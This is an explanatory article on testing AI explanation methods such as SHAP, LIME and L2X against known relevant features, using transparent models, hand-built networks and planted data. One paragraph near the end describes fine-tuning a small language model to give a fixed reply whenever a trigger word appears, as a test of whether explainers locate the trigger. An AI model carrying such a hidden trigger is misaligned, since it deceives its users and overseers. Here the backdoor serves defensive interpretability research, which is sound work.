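# Testing explanations by checking whether their high-weight features are relevant to the prediction

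## What the test asks and what it assumes

Machine-learning models such as neural networks compute their outputs from thousands or millions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers rarely shows why a given input got its output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to supply the reason, very commonly as a list of weights. A method called an explainer splits the input into features, such as words, pixels, image patches or table columns, and gives each feature an explanation weight, a number for how much it mattered to that one prediction.

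Explainers often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six explainers on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Anyone who builds or relies on an explainer therefore needs a way to check it. An early and still popular check is to see whether the features with the highest weights are ones that matter, though the main difficulty is deciding which features matter.

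### Weights for one short review

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) introduces a deliberately simple model to show how explainers differ. The model scores film reviews from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive) by checking three rules in order and stopping at the first that applies. A review containing "very good" gets 0.9, one containing "nice" gets 0.7, and one containing "good" gets 0.6. Any other review gets 0. The model therefore gives 0.9 to "Nice film, acting was very good," a shortened variant of one of the paper's reviews.

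SHAP, one of the best-known explainers, takes its weights from game theory. To weight "good", it considers adding the words to an empty review one at a time and averages how much the output rises when "good" is added, because the rise depends on which words are already there. Over the six possible orders of "very", "good" and "nice" (the other words trigger no rule), the rises for "good" are 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so its weight is 0.417. The same calculation gives "nice" 0.367 and "very" 0.117. The three weights add up to the output of 0.9, apart from rounding.

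*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the review with random words removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The formula's coefficients, only a few of which may be nonzero, are the words' weights.

Gradient methods weight each input number by its slope, which is how fast the output would change if that number moved slightly. They therefore need a model with smooth outputs and cannot run on the three rules above. A slope can mislead where the output has levelled off. For example, Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, avoids this by averaging the slope along the path from a reference input to the real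 one and multiplying by the distance covered.

### Scoring the weights against a relevant subset

Suppose that somebody has settled, before running the explainer, which features matter to the prediction. This is the relevant subset, R. Now take the K features to which the explainer gave the highest weights and call them T. The test counts how far the two sets overlap, and divides the count in two ways:

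- precision at K = |T ∩ R| / K, the share of the high-weight features that are relevant;
- recall at K = |T ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the relevant features that got a high weight.

The rule for "very good" fired on the review, so R contains two of the review's six words, "very" and "good". SHAP's ranking then gets the following scores.

| K | Highest-weight words (T) | Precision | Recall | Average recall of K words picked at random |
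| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | good | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | good, nice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | good, nice, very | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last column matters because a random ranking already does fairly well on a short input, so a recall of one half at K = 3 would not show that the explainer is good. The choice of K also limits the scores. However good the explainer is, recall cannot reach 1 if K is smaller than the size of R, and precision cannot reach 1 if K is larger. Setting K to the size of R conveniently makes precision and recall equal, but it requires R to have a definite size.

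Cutting the list at K also discards the size of the weights, so it no longer matters whether "nice" beat "very" by a lot or a little. A tester also has to decide whether a large negative weight is a high weight. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a flu diagnosis in which "sneeze" and "headache" count for flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. Several scores with other names measure the same overlap. The pointing game, a test for image explainers, checks whether the highest-weight pixel falls inside a marked region, which is precision at K = 1. Intersection over union divides the overlap by the number of features in at least one of the two sets, and gives 1/3 for the review at K = 2.

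SHAP's ranking of "nice" above "very" at K = 2 was not necessarily a mistake. The rule for "nice" never fired, but "nice" arguably deserves some weight because the model would have used it if either "very" or "good" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues distinguish two aims that explainers can have. Some explainers, including SHAP and LIME, divide the output among the features by looking at many altered versions of the input. Others look for a small set of features that is enough by itself to give the same output. For this review, a perfect explainer with the first aim returns the weights above, and one with the second aim returns "very" and "good". A low recall can therefore mean that the explainer is wrong, or that R and the weights measure different things. Camburu and colleagues criticize researchers for comparing the two kinds of explainer directly without noticing that their aims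 differ.

### Scoring by deletion

The other form of the test doesn't need R in advance. It counts a feature as relevant if removing it changes the model's output. Removing either "very" or "good" lowers the review's score from 0.9 to 0.7, because the rule for "nice" then applies, while removing "nice" leaves the score at 0.9. Removing one word at a time therefore identifies the same two relevant words as reading the rules.

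Removing SHAP's top pair, "good" and "nice", leaves no rule that applies, so the output falls to 0. Removing "very" and "good", the words the model actually used, only lowers it to 0.7. By the size of the fall, SHAP's pair is the better explanation. Keeping only the chosen pair favors the pair from the rules, because "very good" alone still gets the full 0.9, while "nice" and "good" get 0.7. The fall after removing the chosen words is called comprehensiveness, and the fall after keeping only those words is called sufficiency, where a smaller fall is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, as happens here. They argue that such conflicts come from choices that the general idea of a faithful explanation leaves open, so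 more careful measurement would not remove them.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that all tests of this kind assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. The example violates the independence assumption because "nice" and "very good" are substitutes, so the effect of deleting one depends on whether the other is still there. Deletion also assumes that the model behaves normally when part of its input is missing. The three rules do, but a neural network may react to the gap itself. A pixel cannot simply be absent, so the tester has to replace it with some other value.

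### Where relevance comes from

Both forms exist because nobody knows the true R for the models people most want explained. Camburu and colleagues note that the reasons behind a neural network's decisions are unknown, and Jacovi and Goldberg add that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Researchers therefore measure properties that a good explanation ought to have, as *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) puts it, or they get relevance from another source. They can explain a transparent model, one simple enough that its relevant features can be read off directly, plant the deciding feature in the training data, ask people to mark the parts of the input that matter, or delete features and observe how the output changes.

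"Relevant" has at least three meanings, and these sources do not all supply the same one. The word can mean that the model uses the feature, that the feature carries information about the correct label, or that people think the feature matters. In easy cases a feature is relevant in all three senses, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

A model can use a word that people would consider irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanations gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word was therefore informative, and the model was using it according to LIME, though people asked to mark the important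 words would not have chosen it. The information did not generalize well, as the same sort of classifier was right on only 57.3% of a fresh set of web pages about the two subjects. The film review shows the opposite case, where most people would underline "nice" because it tells them something about the reviewer's opinion, but the 0.9 came from another rule.

With images, the difference between the features that seem relevant and those the model uses can be less obvious. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) explained a network that recognises handwritten digits. A natural choice of R would be the pixels of the pen stroke, but their explainer also gave high weights to some blank pixels, such as those in the gap at the top of a 4, which would be closed in a 9. When they inverted the highest-weight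 blank pixels, the network's score for the correct digit dropped quickly, so the network did use them. They therefore decided not to use the digit's outline as the standard, because an explainer that scored perfectly on it would have left out part of what the network used.

An explanation can therefore be judged on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used, and on its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it or how well it matches what they expect the model to use. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but is false. That may be worse than no explanation, since the judge will believe it. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to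 recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that an explanation highlighting the snow would be correct but would score badly against an outline of the animal.

Precision and recall therefore measure faithfulness only when R contains the features the model uses. If R comes from human annotations, they measure plausibility, and a poor score could mean either that the explainer is bad or that it accurately explains a bad model. If R comes from planted data, they measure faithfulness only if the model learned to use the planted features. Definitions of faithfulness also differ. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour on a particular input. The difference matters in practice because deletion tests measure only behaviour.

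### How common these tests have been

A 2015 experiment on images of digits is an early example of the deletion form and gave the method its name, pixel flipping. Bach and colleagues inverted pixels from black to white or the reverse. The correct digit's score fell fast when they began with the highest-weight pixels and slowly when they inverted pixels with weights close to zero. LIME's 2016 test of the subset form took two kinds of transparent model and counted how many of the features they used also appeared in the explanations. There were many more variants by 2020. Jacovi and Goldberg's survey of that year lists tests that erase the most relevant words, tests that erase the least relevant, and the pair of scores for removing and keeping the relevant words. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills in removed pixels with a simple guess from their surroundings,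 to avoid visible holes.

The best survey of that period, by Nauta and colleagues, covered papers from 2014 to 2020 at twelve large computer-science conferences and found 312 that introduced a way of explaining models. A third of these offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked right, and 58% had some quantitative evaluation. Their catalogue, which also includes papers that only apply or assess explainers, lists 62 papers that compared explanations with expectations from domain knowledge, 31 that deleted or added features step by step, 18 that used synthetic data and 7 that used a transparent model. Some of the 62 are about written explanations, which have no weights. Even so, the most common comparison was with domain knowledge, which measures plausibility, and few papers used a transparent model, which gives the strongest grounds for treating R as true.

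Another review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), counts proposals for tests rather than uses of them. It sorts 362 publications that proposed a measure or a variant of one into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, contains measures that score explanations against datasets with a known or annotated answer. The second largest, with 75, contains measures that alter features in the order of their weights. Twelve publications propose checks on transparent models, and 10 propose retraining the model after deleting features.

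The practice continues. In their taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey list top-K removal, deletion curves, retraining and overlap with human marks as the main ways to evaluate an explainer, and warn that the last of these mixes plausibility with faithfulness. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores its image explainers by deleting and inserting pixels, which it describes as common practice. Some newer work uses both forms but keeps them separate. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), which studies models that detect faults in electricity supply, compares explanations with the physical location of the disturbance and uses deletion to check whether they reflect what the classifier relies on.

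*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which looked across eleven surveys, reports that the field has no agreed terms and that different papers use the same name for different measures. For example, Shanklin and colleagues use "fidelity" as another word for faithfulness, while Nauta and colleagues use it to mean only that the explanation and the model give the same output, which two systems can do for quite different reasons.

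## Tests on models known to use only certain features

With a transparent model, the tester does not have to guess which features are relevant, but the model has to be simple or unusual in some other way. Later testers mostly try to make the model more realistic while still knowing which features it uses.

### LIME and the gold features

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the paper that introduced LIME. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and trained classifiers on 1,600 reviews from each dataset to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They used the other 400 in each dataset as test cases. The input to the classifiers was the set of words in each review, without their order.

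Ribeiro and colleagues trained two types of classifier that were simple enough for a person to see which words they used. Sparse logistic regression gives every word in the vocabulary a coefficient, most of them zero, and converts the sum of the coefficients of the words in a review into a probability. It uses only the words in the review that have nonzero coefficients. A decision tree checks for one word at a time, and each answer determines which word it checks next, until it reaches a prediction. It uses only the words it checked. Both classifiers were trained to use at most 10 features for any review, and the features they used for a review were called its gold features.

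They then took the 10 words that each explainer ranked as most important (K = 10) and measured recall, the share of the gold features that were among those words, averaged over the test reviews. LIME, which used 15,000 altered copies of each review, recovered more than 90% of the gold features for both classifiers on both datasets. They compared it with a random choice of words, a greedy deletion procedure, and Parzen, a gradient method that first builds a smooth approximation of the whole classifier. Parzen's recall was low overall, which Ribeiro and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many input features.

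The greedy procedure repeatedly removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, stopping when the prediction changes or 10 words are gone. It did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. For example, a tree might predict a positive review if it finds "excellent", and otherwise check for "wonderful" and predict a positive review if it finds that. If a review contains both words, the tree checks only "excellent". Deleting "excellent" makes the tree check for "wonderful", which gives the same answer, and deleting "wonderful" changes nothing. Since no single deletion has an effect, the procedure can't distinguish the gold feature from any other word. LIME removes many words at once, so some of its copies of the review lack both words. The output drops on those copies, which gives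 both words a positive weight.

In this example, LIME would get a recall of 1 even though it also listed "wonderful", a word the tree never checked. Ribeiro and colleagues report only recall, which mistakes of this kind don't lower. A review may have only three gold features, in which case a list of 10 words that includes all three has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.3. The greedy procedure can have low recall because it stops as soon as the prediction changes. If deleting two words is enough, it returns only those two and misses any other gold features, even if both words are gold.

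An explainer that found the right words but gave each one the wrong sign would also pass. The logistic regression half of the test suits LIME unusually well, because LIME's explanation and the model are both linear formulas with at most 10 words, apart from the model's final conversion to a probability. The trees are a harder case, so LIME's recall on them is more informative.

The result still covers only small trees. Elsewhere in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees that took averaged word vectors as input, but they could not include it in this test because nobody can read its gold features from the model. They also acknowledge that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful.

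### Four ways to check an explainer

Camburu and colleagues wanted a test on a neural network trained on real text, and they explain why by sorting existing evaluations into four kinds:

- Tests on transparent models measure faithfulness accurately, but linear models and decision trees may not be representative of large neural networks.
- Tests on synthetic tasks let the researcher control which features matter and put no limit on the size of the model. However, an artificial task may lead the model to learn a simpler function than a real task would, which makes the explainer's job easier.
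- Some tests assume that an accurate model behaves reasonably, for example that a sentiment classifier relies on adjectives that agree with its prediction. But accurate networks often rely on accidental patterns in their training data.
- Tests of simulatability ask people to predict a model's outputs after they have seen explanations. Camburu and colleagues consider this a good proxy for real use, but expensive.

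Their own test uses a network that makes its predictions in two steps, which shows part of what it relies on.

### A network that selects words before it predicts

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola designed the network in 2016. Its first part, the selector, picks some of the words in a review. Its second part, the predictor, receives only those words and outputs a rating. The two parts are trained together on the correct ratings, with no labels for which words to pick. One penalty discourages selecting many words, and another discourages selecting scattered words instead of phrases. Camburu and colleagues trained three copies on about 100,000 beer reviews to predict the reviewer's rating of the beer's appearance, aroma or palate on a scale from 0 to 1.

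Unselected words can be relevant even though the predictor never receives them. The selector does receive them, and its choice of which words to pass on can tell the predictor something about the rest of the text. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake and illustrate it with an imaginary network. If a review contains "very good", the selector passes on only "very" and the predictor outputs 1. If it contains "not good", the selector passes on "not" and the predictor outputs 0.1. If it contains "good" without either of these, the selector passes on "good" and the output is 0.8. In all other cases it selects nothing and the output is 0.5. The word "good" matters in the first two cases, but the network doesn't select it.

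Their check runs the selector a second time. If S(x) is the set of words selected from review x and P is the predictor, the network's output is P(S(x)). The check deletes every unselected word and runs the network on the rest, which gives a new selection, S(S(x)), and a new output, P(S(S(x))). If S(S(x)) = S(x), the output is unchanged, so the selected words alone are enough to produce it. In the imaginary network, a review cut down to "very" leads to an empty selection and an output of 0.5 instead of 1, so the check fails. Camburu and colleagues keep only the reviews that pass.

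Their 2019 conclusion that the unselected words in these reviews contribute nothing doesn't quite follow from their proof. The proof assumes that deleting an influential word would change the output, and infers that if deleting all the unselected words changes nothing, none of them was influential. But two influential words can cancel each other out, so that deleting either one changes the output and deleting both does not. In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu made the weaker claim that the selected words are sufficient, and warned that unselected words may still matter if they cancel out or are redundant.

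Redundant words can make the beer test unfair to SHAP in particular. Suppose a network of this kind behaved like the film-review model described earlier and selected "very" and "good" but not "nice". The test would count SHAP's ranking of "nice" above "very" as an error, although that ranking is correct by SHAP's definition.

Camburu proposes further checks. One is to run the network on the unselected words alone. If its output differs from the output for an empty review, at least one of those words carries a signal that the network would have used. Another is to delete the unselected words one at a time, since any change in the output reveals a group of words whose effects cancel out. Both checks can miss such groups. If either "amazing" or "awesome" is enough to cancel either "horrible" or "awful", then deleting any one of the four from a review that contains them all changes nothing. Camburu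 left these checks for future work, so the published error rates were computed without them.

### Finding words that are clearly relevant

Even the selected words are not all relevant. The penalty for scattered selections encourages the selector to include fillers such as "the" and "a", and ranking a filler low is not a mistake. Camburu and colleagues therefore use deletion to find the selected words that must matter. They remove one selected word, run the predictor on the rest, and call the word clearly relevant if the output changes by at least 0.1, the step between ratings on this scale. They discard reviews with no clearly relevant word.

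The procedure is cautious about which words it counts as clearly relevant. On average, an aroma review had 139 words, of which the network selected about 11, and only 1.16 were clearly relevant. The procedure does not establish whether the other ten or so selected words are relevant, and the test never penalises an explainer for where it ranks them. Some of them may even be essential in combination, because if two words can replace each other, removing one at a time would not show that either is relevant.

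Deleting a word can also make it look more important than it is. Camburu gives the example of a model that scores a beer's smell by finding the opinion words closest to the word "smell". On "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" it outputs −0.3, the value it assigns to "peculiar". Without "Tastes", the model links "horrible" to "smell" instead, and the output drops to −1. "Tastes" therefore looks highly relevant, though its only effect was to stop the model from applying "horrible" to the smell. Camburu acknowledges that some of the clearly relevant words in her test might be of this type.

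### How often the explainers went wrong

A correct ranking should put every clearly relevant word above every unselected word, and its first word should be one the network selected. Camburu and colleagues measure three errors:

- top-word error: the percentage of reviews in which the explainer's highest-ranked word is unselected;
- misranking rate: the percentage of reviews in which at least one unselected word ranks above a clearly relevant one;
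- misranking count: the average number of unselected words that rank above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant word.

For example, suppose a review has one clearly relevant word, and an explainer ranks a selected word of unknown importance first, two unselected words next, and the relevant word fourth. There is no top-word error, but the review counts towards the misranking rate and adds two words to the misranking count.

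The test covered LIME, SHAP and L2X, which learns to pick the K words that carry the most information about the model's output. About 44,600 reviews remained across the three aspects, and each explainer ran once.

| Aspect | Explainer | Top-word error (%) | Misranking rate (%) | Misranking count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24 | 24.39 | 7.02 |
| | SHAP | 4.74 | 16.81 | 1.16 |
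| | L2X | 6.58 | 28.85 | 3.54 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.79 | 32.08 | 12.74 |
| | SHAP | 4.24 | 13.53 | 0.83 |
| | L2X | 12.95 | 31.61 | 4.41 |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92 | 13.93 | 3.48 |
| | SHAP | 2.65 | 9.20 | 9.25 |
| | L2X | 12.77 | 29.83 | 3.70 |

In 14.79% of aroma reviews, LIME ranked a word the network hadn't selected as the most important. A random ranking would do this in almost 90% of reviews, because roughly that share of words is unselected. The explainers clearly reflect what the network does, but a user reading one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

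SHAP's figures for palate can't all be right. If only 9.20% of the reviews contain a misranked word, an average of 9.25 misranked words over all reviews means that the affected reviews average about 100 each. The standard deviation would then be at least 29, but the paper gives 9.70. The misranking count is probably wrong, since SHAP has the lowest scores for palate on the other two measures.

L2X generally did worse than SHAP, and often worse than LIME, although it is the only one of the three designed to find a small sufficient set of words, which is what the test rewards. Camburu and colleagues suspect that L2X did worse because K, the number of words it selects, must be set in advance. They set K to 23, 18 and 13 for appearance, aroma and palate, the average number of words that human annotators had highlighted, but the network selected about 17, 11 and 9.

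One palate review shows why they distrust tests based on what seems reasonable. The only word the network selected was "gorgeous". LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" first and "lacing" second. L2X's top words were "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing", and "gorgeous" was not among its first 13. A person judging the explanations would probably have preferred "mouthfeel" to "gorgeous", since palate is about how a beer feels in the mouth and "gorgeous" sounds like a comment on its looks.

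### The reviews that drop out

Two checks removed most of the reviews before they reached the explainers. The check for handshakes removed 15.9% of the appearance reviews, 39.2% of the palate reviews and 72.0% of the aroma reviews. The requirement of at least one clearly relevant word then removed 73.2%, 66.5% and 58.0% of the remaining reviews, respectively. This left about 23% of the appearance reviews, 20% of the palate reviews and 12% of the aroma reviews.

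The 72.0% does not mean that the network used handshakes in 72% of aroma reviews, because a review fails the check even if the selector only drops a "the" from the end of a phrase the second time. Camburu noticed that the output often barely changed when the selection did, so many of these reviews might have passed if the check had compared outputs instead of selections.

Requiring a clearly relevant word matters more for interpreting the error rates. It keeps only reviews where one word moves the rating by a full step, which excludes those where the influence is spread over a phrase. A single word with a large effect is probably easier for an explainer to find, so the explainers could do worse on the excluded reviews. The test can't measure this because the network provides no certain answer for those reviews.

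Camburu and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient. An explainer that fails has made a definite mistake, at least if it aims to find the sufficient words, but one that passes has only avoided certain mistakes. They add that the test set belongs to one trained network, and that training the same design from a different starting point could give a different set of reviews. The network is much larger than a 10-feature tree and learned from real reviews, but it is still a special case because its designers built it to make predictions from a short selection of words, whereas an ordinary network may use every word a little.

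### Additive explainers on additive models

The tests on product and beer reviews only check which words come out on top. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, also checked the size of the weights. They used models whose output is a sum of separate effects,

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x),

where each effect reads either one feature or a small group of features. The amount an effect adds to the output is its contribution, so the correct explanation is a list of numbers. LIME and SHAP also express an output as a sum of contributions, and a model of this form ought to suit them.

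Explainers report their weights in different units, which complicates the comparison. Take a model that outputs 3x, where x is 4 for a given input and has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The coefficient is 3 and the contribution is 12. SHAP measures from the average output and reports 9. LIME standardises its inputs first and reports 6. All four values are valid, but earlier studies had scored LIME and SHAP directly against the coefficients. Carmichael and Scheirer convert every weight into a contribution before comparing.

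Interactions between features also complicate the test. If a model contains the effect x₁ × x₂, an explainer that gives one weight per feature has no weight for the pair, so Carmichael and Scheirer add its weights for x₁ and x₂ and compare the sum with the effect. This avoids penalising an explainer for how it divides the credit between the two features. But if the effects overlap so much that all the features form one group, the test compares only the total, and any explainer whose weights add up to the output passes. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report a measure of how finely the effects matched.

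One test used 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. SHAP was the most accurate. LIME could explain only 39% of the formulas, against 91% for SHAP, often because the formula was undefined for LIME's altered inputs. LIME's average error seems to fall as features are added, but only because the formulas it could still explain were the simpler ones.

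They also trained additive models on real data about house prices, criminal reoffending, home loans and handwritten digits. Here they measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if the explained contributions are in the same proportions as the true ones and 1 if the two sets are unrelated. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the house, reoffending and loan data and 0.049 on the digits, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. In the house-price data, one feature is derived from the proportion of Black residents in an area. SHAP came close to the true effect of this feature on a neural network's predictions. LIME recovered only its average size. MAPLE, another explainer that fits local linear formulas, missed it entirely, so someone using it to check the model for racial discrimination would have found nothing.

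Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that additive explainers do not reliably explain even additive models, and argue that explainers that struggle here should not be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which contain more higher-order interactions. This is a good argument about SHAP's errors on interactions. It is weaker for LIME, because part of LIME's error comes from converting its weights into contributions. LIME estimates a slope, which the conversion multiplies by the feature's value, and this gives the true contribution only if the effect is a straight line through zero. For the effect x² at x = 2, the contribution and the slope are both 4, so the conversion would turn a perfect estimate of the slope into a contribution of 8. The test favors SHAP, because its weights for a model without interactions are by definition the contributions minus their averages, which is the quantity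 the test measures them against. Carmichael and Scheirer also left the explainers' settings mostly at their defaults, and LIME's results depend heavily on what counts as a nearby input.

A newer study shows that estimation alone can cause errors. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose effects can be read off as curves, to identify people who had had a heart attack from the answers of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. They compared each explainer's ranking of features with the model's exact ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP weights from a sample of feature combinations, reached a τ of 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870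 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.626 however many samples it used.

The intersection over union between LIME's ten strongest features and the true ten was 0.45. That means about six features matched, slightly better than the paper's description of roughly half misidentified. This is a recall of about 62%, well below the 90% in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differ. A 10-feature model either uses a word or doesn't, while the survey model can use dozens of features to different degrees, so small errors can push one out of the top ten. The rankings also describe each feature's importance across the whole population, so they don't show how accurate LIME is for one person.

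### Networks with a mechanism set by hand

Researchers can also make a neural network transparent by setting its weights by hand instead of training it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each do one thing, modeled on software unit tests, which check one function at a time. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, some features cancel the effect of others, as when a normal temperature would lower a patient's estimated risk of death unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. In a third, the weight of one feature depends on another. The researchers obtained the correct explanation weights by resetting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and measured each explanation's mean squared error against those weights.

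| Explainer | Weighted sum | Features that cancel | Features that interact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| LIME (sparse version) | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 |

Every explainer was almost perfect on the weighted sum, which is the closest of the three to the logistic regression in Ribeiro and colleagues' test. Their errors and ranking changed when features depended on each other. Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same quantity as SHAP by adding features in random orders, did best on cancellation, probably because it tries many combinations. Part of its error on interacting features may come from a difference in definition, because credit for an interaction can be divided in more than one way and the reference answer uses only one.

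An explainer that fails on a network with a known mechanism may do well on another network with similar behaviour. In the hand-built network, cancellation sets the hidden-layer gradients to zero, so integrated gradients gives both conflicting features zero weight. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data, and integrated gradients had an error of only 0.060 on these, even though they did not match the intended behaviour exactly. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients disappear. They warn that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

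Knowing the correct weights makes faults in software easier to find. In another of Lee and colleagues' networks, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. These inputs don't change the probabilities, so they should get no weight, but DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, gave them a large weight and had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used library of explainers, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. When they followed the original description of DeepLIFT, the error fell to zero. On an ordinary network, where nobody knows the correct weights, the same fault could easily have been mistaken for a disagreement between explainers.

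This kind of test is hard to extend to language models. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, partly to provide test cases for interpretability tools. Researchers can use it to check a tool on a transformer they fully understand, but the paper says nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model this way.

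Lee and colleagues instead took a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and trained it further to give one fixed reply whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which reacts to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. They then measured how much of the explanation weight fell on the trigger. For the more reliable version, the share was 100% for deleting each word in turn, 67% for Shapley value sampling, 37% for LIME, 14% for KernelSHAP and 4% for integrated gradients. The perfect score for deletion is not surprising, since removing the trigger is what stops the fixed reply. For the less reliable version, no explainer put more than 8% of the weight on the trigger. The explainers may have failed to detect the trigger, or the model may also have been reacting to the rest of the prompt. Nobody can tell which by reading the model's weights,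 because the behaviour was learned in training.

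## Tests with features planted in the data

With planted data, a tester can use a network's accuracy to establish which features it uses. The tester builds a dataset in which only certain features carry information about the label, trains an ordinary network on it, and measures the network's accuracy on new examples. If the accuracy is higher than any model could reach without the planted features, the network must be using them, and they become the relevant subset, R. This works for a network of any size, but only if high accuracy is impossible without using the planted features.

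### Ten numbers and a known formula

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, an explainer that picks the K most informative features, and tested it on four small tasks. Each input is a list of ten random numbers, and a formula computes a quantity g from a few of them. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + g), in the notation of *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022), which reuses the tasks.

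| Task | g | Relevant features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | exp(x₁x₂) | 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | exp(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4) | 1 to 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | exp(−100 sin(2x₁) + 2·abs(x₂) + x₃ + e^(−x₄)) | 1 to 4 |
| Switch | x₁ decides whether x₂ to x₅ go into the orange-skin formula or x₆ to x₉ into the additive one | 1, and either 2 to 5 or 6 to 9 |

In the XOR task, the label depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, so neither is informative alone. In the switch task, x₁ is near 3 or −3, and R changes from one input to the next.

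Chen and colleagues trained a network on each task and assumed from its error rate that it had learned to use the relevant features and ignore the others. They then calculated the median rank each explainer gave the relevant features. L2X did best on the additive and switch tasks, and tied with SHAP and DeepLIFT on XOR. Every explainer was nearly perfect on the orange skin task.

The assumption is doubtful for the additive task. The term with the factor of 100 exceeds 5 in absolute value for about 97% of inputs, while the other three terms add up to about 3 on average. A network could therefore be right for almost all inputs by using x₁ alone, and in that case an explainer would be correct to give x₂, x₃ and x₄ no weight.

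The median rank can also hide a serious mistake. If an explainer ranks the four active features of the switch task first to fourth and puts x₁ last, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Their median is 3, the best possible score, even though the explainer missed the feature that determines which formula applies. L2X tends to miss this feature. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) reports that L2X selected it for 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of inputs on three tasks of this kind. L2X trains a selector and a predictor together, so the selector can learn to pass information through its choice of features, as in the beer-review network. Selecting features 2 to 5 already reveals which formula applies, so selecting x₁ as well gains little. *Hide&Seek* (2026) reports that on similar tasks with uncorrelated features, SHAP found the switch 81% of the time, L2X 58% and LIME 18%.

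### Making the planted feature indispensable

Planting a feature in real data is harder, because the data already contain features that predict the label, and the model may not use the planted one. Suppose a cancer center stamps the time on its X-ray images and a general hospital does not. Most of the stamped images show cancer, so a model could learn to look for the stamp, but it could also learn to look for tumors.

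Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, deal with this by randomly flipping labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original image then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the original image is useless for predicting the label. They then alter part of each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to the positive class only. A model that exceeds that accuracy limit must be using the alteration, because luck is not a realistic explanation. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the chance of guessing at least 95% of the labels correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

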